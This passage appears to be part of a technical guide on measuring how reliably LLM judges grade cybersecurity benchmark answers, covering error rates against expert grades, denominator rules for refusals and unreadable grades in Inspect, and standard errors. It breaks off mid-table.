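A judge model's capability matters most when the grading is strict. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), judges labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both agreed with a human about 84% of the time on a loose measure that treated correct and incomplete answers alike. On the strict measure, Claude agreed 68.7% of the time and Llama only 54.2%. A small judge may be good enough to separate incorrect answers from the rest but too weak to decide which of the remaining answers are complete.

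There may be no stronger model available to judge the newest models. Researchers can correct a judge's score using a sample of human grades, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. A good reference answer can make the judge more accurate at grading answers than it would be at answering the questions itself.

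The easiest way to guarantee that the judge model stays the same is to use one that the team can download and run itself. A company that hosts a model may update it without changing its name, or withdraw it. If the team must change judges between two evaluations, it should regrade the old answers with the new judge before comparing the scores.

Cost should rarely determine the choice of judge for 200 answers. Suppose each grading prompt has 6,000 tokens, mostly from the threat report, and the judge costs $3 per million input tokens. One pass then costs $3.60, plus a little for the judge's replies. For 40,000 answers, the same prompts would cost $720 per pass, so a cheaper judge or a shorter prompt could be worth testing. Both amounts are still far below the cost of human grading. Dev and colleagues found that a judge with a single rubric cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert graders.

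When every suitable judge is related to one of the evaluated models, the team can use two judges from different families and publish both sets of scores. If the judges disagree about which model is better, the grades alone don't support a ranking, and experts should grade the answers that the judges graded differently.

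## Testing the judge against expert grades

To find out how often its judge is wrong, a team has to compare the judge's grades with those of security experts on the same answers. The comparison should give the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Many benchmarks publish only an agreement rate, which can be high even when the judge accepts many incorrect answers.

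### Collecting the expert grades

The team with the 200 questions could do this in five steps:

1. Draw about 100 answers at random, with an equal number from every evaluated model, because a judge can be reliable on one model's answers and poor on another's. Each answer should come from a different question, so that one confusing question doesn't count several times.
2. Give two security experts the question, the report, the criterion and the answer. Hide the model's name and the judge's grade.
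3. Have the experts grade every answer separately as correct or incorrect, and flag any criterion they think is wrong.
4. Record how often the experts agree, then ask them to discuss the answers on which they differ. A third expert can decide any that they can't settle.
5. Count how many answers fall into each combination of expert grade and judge grade.

If each grade takes five minutes, the two experts need about 17 hours between them, plus time for discussion.

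The experts need the report so that they can catch mistakes in the criterion instead of repeating them. They also need the criterion, because without it they might demand more or less detail than the team intended. If they find a mistake in a criterion, the team should correct it and have the judge regrade the affected answers before comparing the judge's grades with the experts'.

Experts who see the judge's grade first may go along with it, especially if it comes with a plausible explanation. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts reviewed a judge's assessments instead of grading the answers themselves, and found 74% and 71% of the assessments acceptable. These approval rates don't show how often the experts would have given the same grade on their own.

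### Calculating the error rates

Suppose the experts decide that 60 of the 100 answers are correct and 40 are incorrect. The table compares their grades with the judge's.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| Judge: incorrect | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The team can calculate five measures from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
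|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (q1) | correct answers accepted / all correct answers | 57/60 = 0.95 |
| Specificity (q0) | incorrect answers rejected / all incorrect answers | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Percent agreement | answers with the same grade from both / all answers | 87/100 = 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.72 |
| Youden's J | q1 + q0 − 1 | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. The experts accept 60% of the answers and the judge accepts 67%. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, both would accept an answer 0.60 × 0.67 = 40.2% of the time and both would reject it 0.40 × 0.33 = 13.2% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 53.4%. The observed agreement is 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.534)/(1 − 0.534), or 0.72.

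Youden's J measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It equals the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones, here 0.95 − 0.25. A judge that accepted every answer would have a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0.

J also shows how much a judge shrinks the differences between models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive this relationship:

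measured difference = J × true difference

With a J of 0.70, a model that is truly 10 points better than another will appear about 7 points better on average. This holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers. If it is more lenient towards one of them, it could rank them in the wrong order.

Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.85 in the example, compared with 0.5 for a judge that guesses. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

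### Why agreement alone misleads

The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 87% of answers, but it accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. It marks 67 answers correct and the experts mark 60, so the raw accuracy on this sample is seven percentage points too high.

Another judge could have the same 87% agreement by rejecting 13 correct answers and accepting no incorrect ones. Its raw accuracy would be 0.47, 13 points too low. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* mostly made this kind of error. *Judging the Judges* tested 13 judges on answers from nine models and found that judges with high agreement could still give scores very different from the human scores. Even the best judges' scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points.

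Agreement also depends on how many of the answers are correct. The next table applies the example judge's error rates to three sets of answers.

| Share of answers truly correct | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 87% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 93% | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Agreement is highest when most answers are correct, because this judge rarely rejects a correct one. A judge that accepted every answer would agree with the experts on 90% of the answers in the last row.

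Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still varies with the mix of answers. In the maritime study, the two experts' ratings of the judge's explanations matched 66% of the time. Because the experts gave some ratings much more often than others, they would have agreed 61% of the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.12. A low kappa can therefore come from a lopsided sample as well as from poor grading.

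A team that chooses a judge by its agreement with the correct labels can pick the worse one. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses. The second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second agreed with the correct labels more often (90% against 85%) but had the lower J (0.49 against 0.61).

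Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for selecting by agreement. The advantage could be smaller in practice because the simulation included judges with error rates from 0 to 100%, and a team would immediately discard most of those judges.

J does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 has the same J as a strict judge with those two figures reversed. The team should therefore publish all four counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

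### How uncertain 30 out of 40 is

The specificity of 0.75 comes from only 40 incorrect answers. Another 40 might have given a noticeably different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range for a proportion:

interval = [q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *q* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of answers it is based on, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the specificity of 30 out of 40, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.86, so the judge might accept from about 14% to 40% of wrong answers. For the sensitivity of 57 out of 60, the interval is narrower, from 0.86 to 0.98. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, especially with small samples, and Inspect provides it as the function `ci_wilson`.

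The uncertainties in q1 and q0 both contribute to the uncertainty in J. The approximate standard error of J is √[q1(1 − q1)/60 + q0(1 − q0)/40] = 0.074, so J could plausibly be between about 0.55 and 0.85.

To measure a specificity near 0.75 to within 5 points either way, the experts would need about 290 incorrect answers. At the rate in this sample, they would have to grade more than 700 answers to find that many. Checking each model separately is even harder. If the 100 answers came equally from four models, each model would have only about ten incorrect answers, enough to reveal a very large difference in the judge's leniency between models but not a moderate one.

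Sampling extra answers from those the judge rejected yields more incorrect answers but distorts the measured error rates. If the team sampled 50 answers that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected, the measured specificity in the example would be about 0.86 instead of 0.75, because the sample would contain too many of the wrong answers that the judge rejected. The team can correct for this by weighting each group by its true share of all the answers. A simpler way to find more wrong answers is to take extra answers from the weaker models or the harder questions, as long as the team also checks whether the judge's error rates differ there.

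The team should test the judge on a fresh sample of answers, not on answers it used to improve the grading prompt or to choose between candidate judges. If the team compares four judges on the same 100 answers, the one with the best results probably had some luck, so its measured error rates will look slightly too good. The team also needs to test the judge again after changing the judge model, the grading prompt or many of the criteria, and when it adds a new kind of question.

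### Tests against security experts

The published test closest to the team's situation is by Cheng and colleagues, whose judge, GPT-4, grades individual claims about threat reports. Three experts, each with at least three years' experience in threat intelligence, separately graded 115 claims from a random 20% of the questions that required several documents. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.93. GPT-4's kappa with their consensus was 0.85 overall and ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across the three question types. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 108 of the 115 claims.

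Cheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by subtracting the experts' scores from the judge's for six models. The average difference was +0.021 for two GPT models and +0.008 for four others. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a bias of a few points. They also publish kappa without the underlying counts, so a reader can't calculate sensitivity or specificity. A single claim is also probably easier to grade than a whole answer.

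Berriche and colleagues validated the judge in their audit in two stages. They first checked 80 randomly chosen decisions, ten from each benchmark, and agreed with all of them. Only 16 of those decisions were about answers that the audit calls open-ended. By the Wilson formula, a judge that grades all 16 correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 19% on such answers.

They then selected 120 harder cases. In half of them, the judge had found no final answer in the model's reply. In the other half, the judge and a fixed pattern gave different results for a multiple-choice or true-or-false reply. Two annotators labelled the cases independently and disagreed on only one (kappa 0.93). The judge was right in 113 cases, or 94.2% (interval 88.4% to 97.1%). Its seven errors included crediting an answer the model had never settled on and missing a final answer the model had given. This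 is good evidence that the judge can extract letters, codes and names from untidy replies, but not that it can grade explanations.

*SecRespond* grades on a scale. The three judges and the security expert gave scores within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints, and the average gap was 0.15 points. Because only one expert graded, the comparison can't show whether a second would have graded differently.

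In Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025), in *PentestJudge*, the judge assesses how an AI agent carried out a simulated break-in. The agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable Windows network, making an average of 138 tool calls per attempt. Experienced penetration testers and several judge models then decided whether the agent had met a series of yes-or-no requirements, such as staying away from machines that were off limits. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.83, which in this setting is:

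F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

F1 leaves out correct rejections, so it can be high even for a judge that accepts too much. In the team's sample, a judge that accepted all 100 answers would get an F1 of 120/(120 + 40), or 0.75. If the agent had met 71% of the requirements, a judge that marked every requirement as met would have matched the 0.83. Caldwell and colleagues include a judge that guesses at random as a baseline, but one that accepts everything would often be harder to beat. They also assume the human grades contain no errors, because similarly skilled testers didn't disagree when grading the same attempt.

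Explanations of computer scripts are a harder test because the same script can be described in many acceptable ways. *Evaluating LLM Judges in Cybersecurity Script Analysis*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses more than 1,000 clean and malicious scripts with summaries that experts checked and edited. A model writes its own summary of each script, and several judges grade it against the expert-edited version. Experts then assess the judges' evaluations to find which judges do best. The paper also examines the effects of self-preference and prompting. Its public dataset is useful for testing judges on security text, but these expert ratings mainly show which judge is better, and a team also needs to know how often that judge accepts a wrong summary.

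Percent agreement is less of a problem when a judge chooses the better of two answers, because guessing gives about 50% agreement whichever answers are used. This makes the 80% agreement with security experts in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* fairly easy to interpret. However, a judge can correctly pick the better answer even when both are wrong.

### Expert-graded answers in other fields

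Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had expert scores for essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Their best judge models matched those scores about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts did, and sometimes better. That is a low standard for specialist questions, because a non-expert may miss the same technical mistakes as the judge.

They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's, as a fraction of the scale's length. With right-or-wrong grades, this is the disagreement rate, which was 13% in the team's example. Like percent agreement, the measure has the drawback of counting lenient and strict errors alike.

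A judge's scores can also correlate with experts' scores when the judge is too lenient. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, compares a judge with three experts on two sets of items, labelled defence and harm. The judge ranked the items similarly to the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were higher than the experts' average by 23.8 points on the defence items and 18.4 points on the harm items. Such a judge might be good enough to rank models, but its scores would be far too high to publish without correction.

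### Agreement between judges

Some evaluators test a judge by comparing it with other judges, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that the judges always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works for any number of judges. Inspect can calculate it if the team uses the "collect" setting, which keeps each judge's grade instead of combining the grades by majority vote. The team also has to specify whether the grades are unordered categories, ordered categories or evenly spaced numbers.

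Alpha doesn't use the experts' grades. Suppose three judges all accept the same 67 answers in the team's sample, ten of which are wrong. Alpha would be 1, even though each judge accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. This is plausible because language models often share misconceptions.

*AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which tests models on the security of mobile network equipment, uses Gemma 4 to score the answers and two Qwen models to score them again. It then measures whether the judges rank the answers in the same order. This check can expose an erratic judge, but it would miss any leniency that all three share. It would also miss one judge giving every answer ten extra points, because the order would stay the same.

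The second judge in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a similar limitation. It regraded 437,508 answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of them, and GPT-5.4 ranked first under both judges. This is good evidence that swapping the judges would barely change the scores, but the evidence that the grades are right comes from the 200 decisions that people checked.

Disagreement between judges is more informative, because when two judges give different grades, at least one is wrong. In *AutoMalDesc* (2025), judges compared script summaries from two versions of a model and were split over which version was better. A team in that position shouldn't rely on either verdict without consulting experts. But the experts also need to grade some answers on which all the judges agree, or the team won't find the errors that the judges share.

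Judge models can also agree when experts don't. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The exam rules didn't specify how to grade an answer that left out the decisive legal citation. The examiners split between two defensible readings that put such an answer in different grade bands. Nearly all the judge models chose the reading most examiners preferred, so their grades alone would have shown little sign of the dispute.

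### When the experts disagree

How a team settles disagreements between experts can change the judge's measured error rates. Suppose the two experts initially disagreed about six of the ten wrong answers that the judge accepted, such as "scheduled tasks" for a cron job, and marked them incorrect after discussion. If they had marked all six correct, the judge would have accepted 63 of 66 correct answers and rejected 30 of 34 incorrect ones. Its specificity would be 0.88 instead of 0.75, with no change in its own grades.

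The right response depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them misread the answer or the report, discussion should settle it. If the criterion doesn't specify how much detail an answer needs, the team should add a rule and have the experts and the judge regrade the affected answers. If both grades are reasonable even under a clear criterion, the team can calculate sensitivity and specificity against each expert's grades and publish both results.

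A team shouldn't use the judge's grade to break a tie between experts, because that would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Leaving out the disputed answers has a similar effect, since they are often the hardest to grade. A team that leaves them out should report how many there were.

The experts' original grades also help in interpreting the judge's performance. In *FUSE*, the kappa between experts on overall verdicts was about 0.7, and one expert was consistently stricter than the other two. It would be unreasonable to expect a judge to agree almost perfectly with each of them.

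However, a judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts and a judge compare ten pairs of research reports, with five experts per pair. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the experts had barely any common standard for the judge to match. If security experts disagree that often about a question even when the grading criterion is clear, the team should rewrite the question or leave it out of the accuracy score.

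## Deciding how refusals, unreadable grades and failures count

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers the team chooses to count. When the evaluated model refuses a question or the judge returns no readable grade, the team has to decide whether that answer stays in the denominator. This decision often changes accuracy by only a few points, but on one cybersecurity task accuracy was either 0.2% or 100.0%, depending on the choice.

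### Four events that need a rule

Suppose the team asks how the intruders got into the shipping company's VPN and doesn't get a normal grade. There are four possible reasons:

- **The evaluated model refuses.** It replies that it can't help with hacking, or its provider's content filter blocks the request.
- **The evaluated model answers in an unusable format.** For example, the team asks for an ATT&CK code and the model writes a paragraph without one.
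- **The judge returns no readable grade.** It writes "mostly right" instead of a letter, or declines to grade an answer that contains attack commands.
- **The software fails.** A connection drops, or the scoring code has a bug.

Refusals and badly formatted answers come from the model being tested, so there is a good case for counting them against it. An unreadable grade or a dropped connection doesn't show that the model's answer was wrong. Counting these failures as wrong answers can make accuracy far too low. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval, where every request had failed.

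### Refusals of security questions

Security questions are unusually likely to trigger refusals because they often resemble requests for help with an attack. For example, malware analysts and malware writers both need to know how a piece of malware stays active on a machine, so a content filter may block a question about this regardless of who asks it.

Berriche and colleagues had the providers' filters switched off for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 so that requests wouldn't fail because the questions were about security. That was sensible for an audit of scoring methods, but a company that uses the same models with the filters on could get lower scores.

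Whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer depends on what the team wants to claim. An analyst gets nothing from a refusal, so a score meant for buyers should count it as zero. A researcher measuring what the model knows could exclude refusals, but the resulting score is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 200 questions and answers 124 correctly. Its accuracy is 124/200, or 0.62, on all the questions and 124/180, or 0.69, on those it attempted. The team should publish both figures and the refusal rate.

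Three settings in Inspect can change how a refusal affects the score, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog:

- `fallback_models` lets another model answer when a recent Claude model refuses. The accuracy then belongs to a combination of models. Inspect records each substitution, so the team can count them.
- `fail_on_refusal` turns a refusal into an error. If the run continues, the question normally drops out of the denominator, so a model that refuses often no longer loses marks for it.
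- `retry_refusals` repeats a refused request. A model that answers on the third attempt gets credit that it wouldn't have received from a single attempt.

All three have legitimate uses, but two accuracies aren't comparable if the team used different settings to produce them.

### Inspect's rules for the denominator

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* illustrates the default rules with four answers:

| Answer | Outcome | Value | In the denominator? |
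|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Incorrect | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Error during scoring | None | No |
| 4 | Unreadable grade from the judge | Unscored | No |

The accuracy is 1/2, or 0.5. Inspect reports two scored answers and one unscored answer, and stores the error separately with the answer that caused it. A reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell that the score leaves out half of the answers. If those two answers counted as wrong, accuracy would be 0.25.

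By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first error, so this example assumes the team has allowed some errors. If the team also turns on `score_on_error`, Inspect scores whatever the evaluated model had produced when an error interrupted its work. If the third answer had failed this way and its partial work was wrong, it would count in the denominator and accuracy would be 1/3.

Refusals and empty replies stay in the denominator and score 0, whether a scorer detects them and labels them N (no answer) or a fixed matching rule finds no answer in the requested format and records I (incorrect). `model_graded_qa` normally passes the reply to the judge, whose default instructions offer only C (correct) and I, so a written refusal will probably be counted as a wrong answer. To count refusals separately, the team can instruct the judge to return N for them, as long as the grade pattern accepts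 that letter.

When the judge refuses, its reply contains no grade, so the answer is unscored and excluded from the denominator. A content filter therefore lowers accuracy if it blocks the evaluated model, but removes the answer from the calculation if it blocks the judge.

The answers dropped from the score are unlikely to be a random sample. A judge will probably refuse to grade most often when an answer quotes malware commands or exploit code, and those may be the most detailed answers. If they are also correct more often than the rest, dropping them makes the reported accuracy too low. The reported accuracy will be too high if the judge instead fails mainly on long, confused answers.

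UK AISI notes that Inspect doesn't automatically ask the judge again after an unreadable grade. The `retry_on_error` setting doesn't help, because an unreadable grade isn't an error. When an error does occur, that setting can rerun the whole question, including the evaluated model's answer, so the judge may grade a different answer from the one that caused the problem.

Inspect can also store a reason with each score. The standard codes separate the evaluated model's failures (`refusal`, `no_response` and `invalid_response_format`) from the judge's (`grader_failed`) and from other scoring problems (`scoring_failed`). These codes make each kind easier to count, but they are optional, so a missing code doesn't prove that scoring worked.

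### Unscored answers that disappear in the average

Running several epochs can hide unreadable grades. When a question has several answers, Inspect by default averages their scores before it calculates accuracy, and it counts unscored answers only after that step. If one of two answers is correct and the other is unscored, the question gets 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored question and no unscored ones.

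Suppose the team runs two epochs, which gives 400 answers to its 200 questions. The judge's grade is unreadable for 24 answers, each to a different question. Every question still has at least one readable grade, so Inspect reports 200 scored questions and none unscored, although 6% of the grades are missing. The one remaining grade on each of the 24 affected questions also counts twice as much as a grade on any other question.

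The log keeps the original results for each epoch, and the team should count the missing grades there. They could also use the `frequency` metric, which UK AISI describes as working on the separate epoch scores. With normalisation switched off, it gives the number of answers with each grade. If those numbers add up to 376 instead of 400, 24 answers have no score. The metric also keeps N labels, which the averaging step converts to zeros.

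### Scores from older releases

Inspect used to count an unreadable grade as an incorrect answer. Since release 0.3.245, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 8 July 2026, Inspect has left such answers unscored.

Suppose the judge accepts 124 answers, rejects 64 and returns 12 unreadable grades. Inspect would have reported 124/200, or 0.62, in June and 124/188, or 0.66, in August. A reader might conclude that the model had improved by four percentage points when only the software had changed.

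Several later releases also changed which answers count:

- Until release 0.3.253, on 8 August, an unscored answer could turn into a zero when a team retried a set of evaluations.
- Releases 0.3.259 and 0.3.262 left more answers unscored by changing how Inspect reads malformed grades and combines panel votes.
- Until release 0.3.269, on 25 September, some refusals by xAI's Grok models made the whole question fail. Inspect now treats them as replies stopped by a content filter, so the scorer can mark them wrong.

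The change for Grok can lower a model's accuracy, because questions that used to drop out now stay in the denominator. To compare an old result with a new one, the team should re-score both stored logs with the same release and judge. If a question failed before the model answered, there is no answer to re-score, so the team would have to run it again.

### Two readable answers out of 1,000

The most extreme example in the audit by Berriche and colleagues comes from CTIBench's task of matching vulnerabilities to CWE entries. The benchmark's program leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to the 1,000 questions, and both were right. The program therefore scored it 2/2, or 100.0%. With all the questions in the denominator, the score is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

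Gemma-4 got 70.9% on the same task with the auditors' standardized prompts, settings and scoring, so neither 0.2% nor 100.0% is a good estimate of what it can do. If those were the only two options, 0.2% would still be the better figure to publish, because it would make most readers suspect a fault, whereas 100.0% would look like a perfect result.

Mixing denominators can also distort comparisons between tasks. Gemma-4 originally scored 100% on naming weaknesses and 9.5% on SecEval's multiple-choice questions, so it appeared to be far better at naming weaknesses. In the standardized pipeline, it scored 78.3% on SecEval, about seven points higher than on the weakness task.

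A similar problem affected a SECURE task about software weaknesses. Primus-Nemotron scored 100.0% on its readable answers but about 9% on all the questions. The auditors consider SECURE's published scores consistent with leaving out unreadable answers.

AthenaBench's severity task did not score replies that lacked a readable severity vector, which affected nine of the ten models. The auditors re-scored the same replies and counted each missing vector as a 10-point error, the full range of the severity scale. Gemma-4's score fell the most, from 85.4% to 0.0%. The paper gives a median drop of 55.9 percentage points, but describes it in one place as the median for the affected models and in another as the median for all ten.

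The auditors were right to count the missing vectors, but part of that drop comes from the size of their penalty. AthenaBench's formula reaches zero at an average error of 7.7 points, so counting an unreadable vector as an error of 10 lowers the score more than giving it zero credit would. Suppose half of a model's vectors are perfect and the other half are unreadable. The average error is 5, so the formula gives 100 × (1 − 5/7.7), or 35%. Giving each unreadable vector zero credit would produce 50%.

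In their own software, Berriche and colleagues count empty and unreadable model answers as wrong, and exclude answers for which the request to the judge failed. They present this as one defensible choice of denominator among several. It is a sensible default for a team that has first checked its prompt and token limit. Readers of published scores often can't tell which rule applies, because seven of the eight audited benchmarks don't specify the denominator in their documentation.

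### Bounds for 12 unreadable grades

Suppose again that 12 of the team's 200 grades are unreadable and the judge marked 124 of the other 188 answers correct. The missing grades could all be incorrect, all be correct, or be a mixture. The two extremes give bounds on the accuracy that a complete set of grades would have produced:

lower bound = *C* / *N*

upper bound = (*C* + *U*) / *N*

Here *C* is the number of answers marked correct, *U* is the number with no readable grade, and *N* is the total number of answers.

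| Treatment of the 12 answers | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count all as incorrect | 124/200 | 0.62 |
| Drop them | 124/188 | 0.66 |
| Count all as correct | 136/200 | 0.68 |

Dropping the answers gives the same result as assuming that the judge would have accepted about 66% of them, or eight of the 12. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the other 188 grades. The bounds don't depend on this assumption, and they differ by the share of missing grades, here 12/200, or six points.

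These bounds cover only what the missing grades could have been, so they aren't a confidence interval. They leave out the judge's mistakes on the other 188 answers and the luck in choosing the questions.

Twelve unreadable grades can change a ranking. Suppose a second model has 130 correct answers and no unreadable grades, so its accuracy is 0.65. The first model leads by about one percentage point if the team drops the 12 answers and trails by three if it counts them as incorrect. The team can't say which model did better under this judge until it has readable grades for those answers.

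Getting the missing grades usually takes little effort. The team can read the judge's 12 replies first, since a person may be able to see a grade that the software couldn't extract. It can then correct the grading instructions if necessary and ask the judge to grade those 12 stored answers again. It should decide in advance to accept the first readable grade, and should keep the existing grades for the other 188 answers, because some of those could change in a second pass.

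If eight of the 12 become readable and five of those are correct, the total rises to 129 correct, with four grades still missing. The bounds narrow to 129/200 and 133/200, or about 0.65 and 0.67. An expert could grade the last four answers in about 20 minutes, at the five minutes per answer assumed earlier. The team should report those grades as the expert's, because they don't show how the judge would have graded.

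### What to report

The team should choose its rules before it sees any scores and apply them to every model. For a score that buyers will use, refusals and unusable answers should count as zero. The team should rerun questions that failed because of the software, and regrade answers for which the judge returned no readable grade. If some grades are still missing, it should publish the bounds next to the accuracy.

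It should also publish these counts for each model, taken before any averaging over epochs:

- answers requested, and answers that the judge marked correct, partly correct and incorrect;
- refusals by the evaluated model, with blocks by a provider's filter listed separately where the log shows them;
- empty or badly formatted answers;
- answers without a readable grade, including those that the judge declined to grade;
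- questions that failed because of the software, and how many the team reran.

The settings for content filters, fallback models and retries belong in the same place, along with the Inspect release. In the running example, this would be enough for the main result: "The judge marked 124 of 200 answers correct and returned no readable grade for 12. Accuracy was 0.66 on the 188 graded answers. Over all 200, it would be between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on the grades for the other 12."

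## Computing the standard error and knowing what it leaves out

For 124 correct answers out of 200, the basic formula gives a standard error of 0.034. A better estimate for this team is about 0.051, because its questions come in groups of five, with each group about one report. Neither figure accounts for the judge accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, because both are calculated as if every grade were correct.

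*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted these formulas from other sciences when few question-and-answer evaluations reported error bars. Much of today's practice follows that paper, but later work has criticised parts of it.

### From 200 grades to a standard error

Each answer has a score of 1 or 0, and the average is 0.62. A correct answer is therefore 0.38 above the average, and an incorrect one is 0.62 below it. The team squares these distances and adds them up:

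124 × 0.38² + 76 × 0.62² = 47.12

Dividing by 199, one less than the number of questions, gives a variance of 0.237. This describes the spread of single scores. An average of 200 scores varies much less, because high and low scores partly cancel. If the questions are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of one score divided by the number of questions, and the standard error is its square root:

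standard error = √(0.237/200) = 0.034

When every score is 0 or 1, the shortcut √(p(1 − p)/n) gives almost the same result, but it doesn't suit scores with half marks. Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the shortcut for fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

The usual 95% interval is the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.55 to 0.69. If the team repeated the evaluation many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the accuracy this judge would produce over all such questions. The team would need four times as many questions to halve the interval's width.

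### Which questions the interval is about

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. For this team, the population is every question it might have written about every report it might have chosen, using the same methods. If all 40 reports describe ransomware, the interval does not measure how well the model handles reports on espionage.

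Few teams choose their threat reports at random. The job-search company Indeed says in a 2026 engineering post on error bars that an interval for a hand-picked test set shows how sensitive the score is to the particular items in it. Such an interval is still useful, but it doesn't support a claim about threat reports in general.

Sometimes only the questions in the test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. A company might similarly want to know how a model answers 200 fixed questions about its own response procedures. These questions are not a random sample, so the score varies only between runs of the evaluation. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the US standards agency NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark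 from accuracy on the wider population of questions. A team should decide which of the two it is estimating before it calculates an error bar.

### Small samples and the Wilson interval

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be poor when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did better.

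The difference is largest when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong:

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 124 of 200 | 0.55 to 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

On a small test, a confidence interval computed from the standard error can include impossible accuracies, such as 1.05. It also shrinks to zero width when a model answers every question correctly, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that a model is always right. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

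For the team's 0.62, the choice of interval barely matters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated models with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many were close to 0 or 1, where the usual interval does badly. In a simulation by Indeed, with 200 questions, five runs each, and a true accuracy of 0.70, the usual interval contained the true value in 94.7% of trials. The criticism matters more when the team splits its results into small groups. If it reports a separate accuracy for 20 phishing questions, it should use the Wilson interval.

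### Five questions about each report

The basic formula assumes that the questions are independent, but the team's questions are not, because each report has five of them. A report that describes two intrusions at once may confuse the model on all five, while a short, clear one may make all five easy. Five answers about one report therefore contain less information than five answers about five different reports.

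Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (s*ᵢ* − s̄)(s*ⱼ* − s̄)

Here s*ᵢ* and s*ⱼ* are the scores on two different questions about the same report, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If answers about the same report tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products cancel out.

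With five questions per report, there is a quicker way to get the same result. The average report has 5 × 0.62 = 3.1 correct answers, so the team can measure how far each report is from 3.1. Suppose the 124 correct answers fall like this:

| Correct answers in the report | Number of reports | Squared distance from 3.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 3.61 | 32.49 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.81 | 8.91 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
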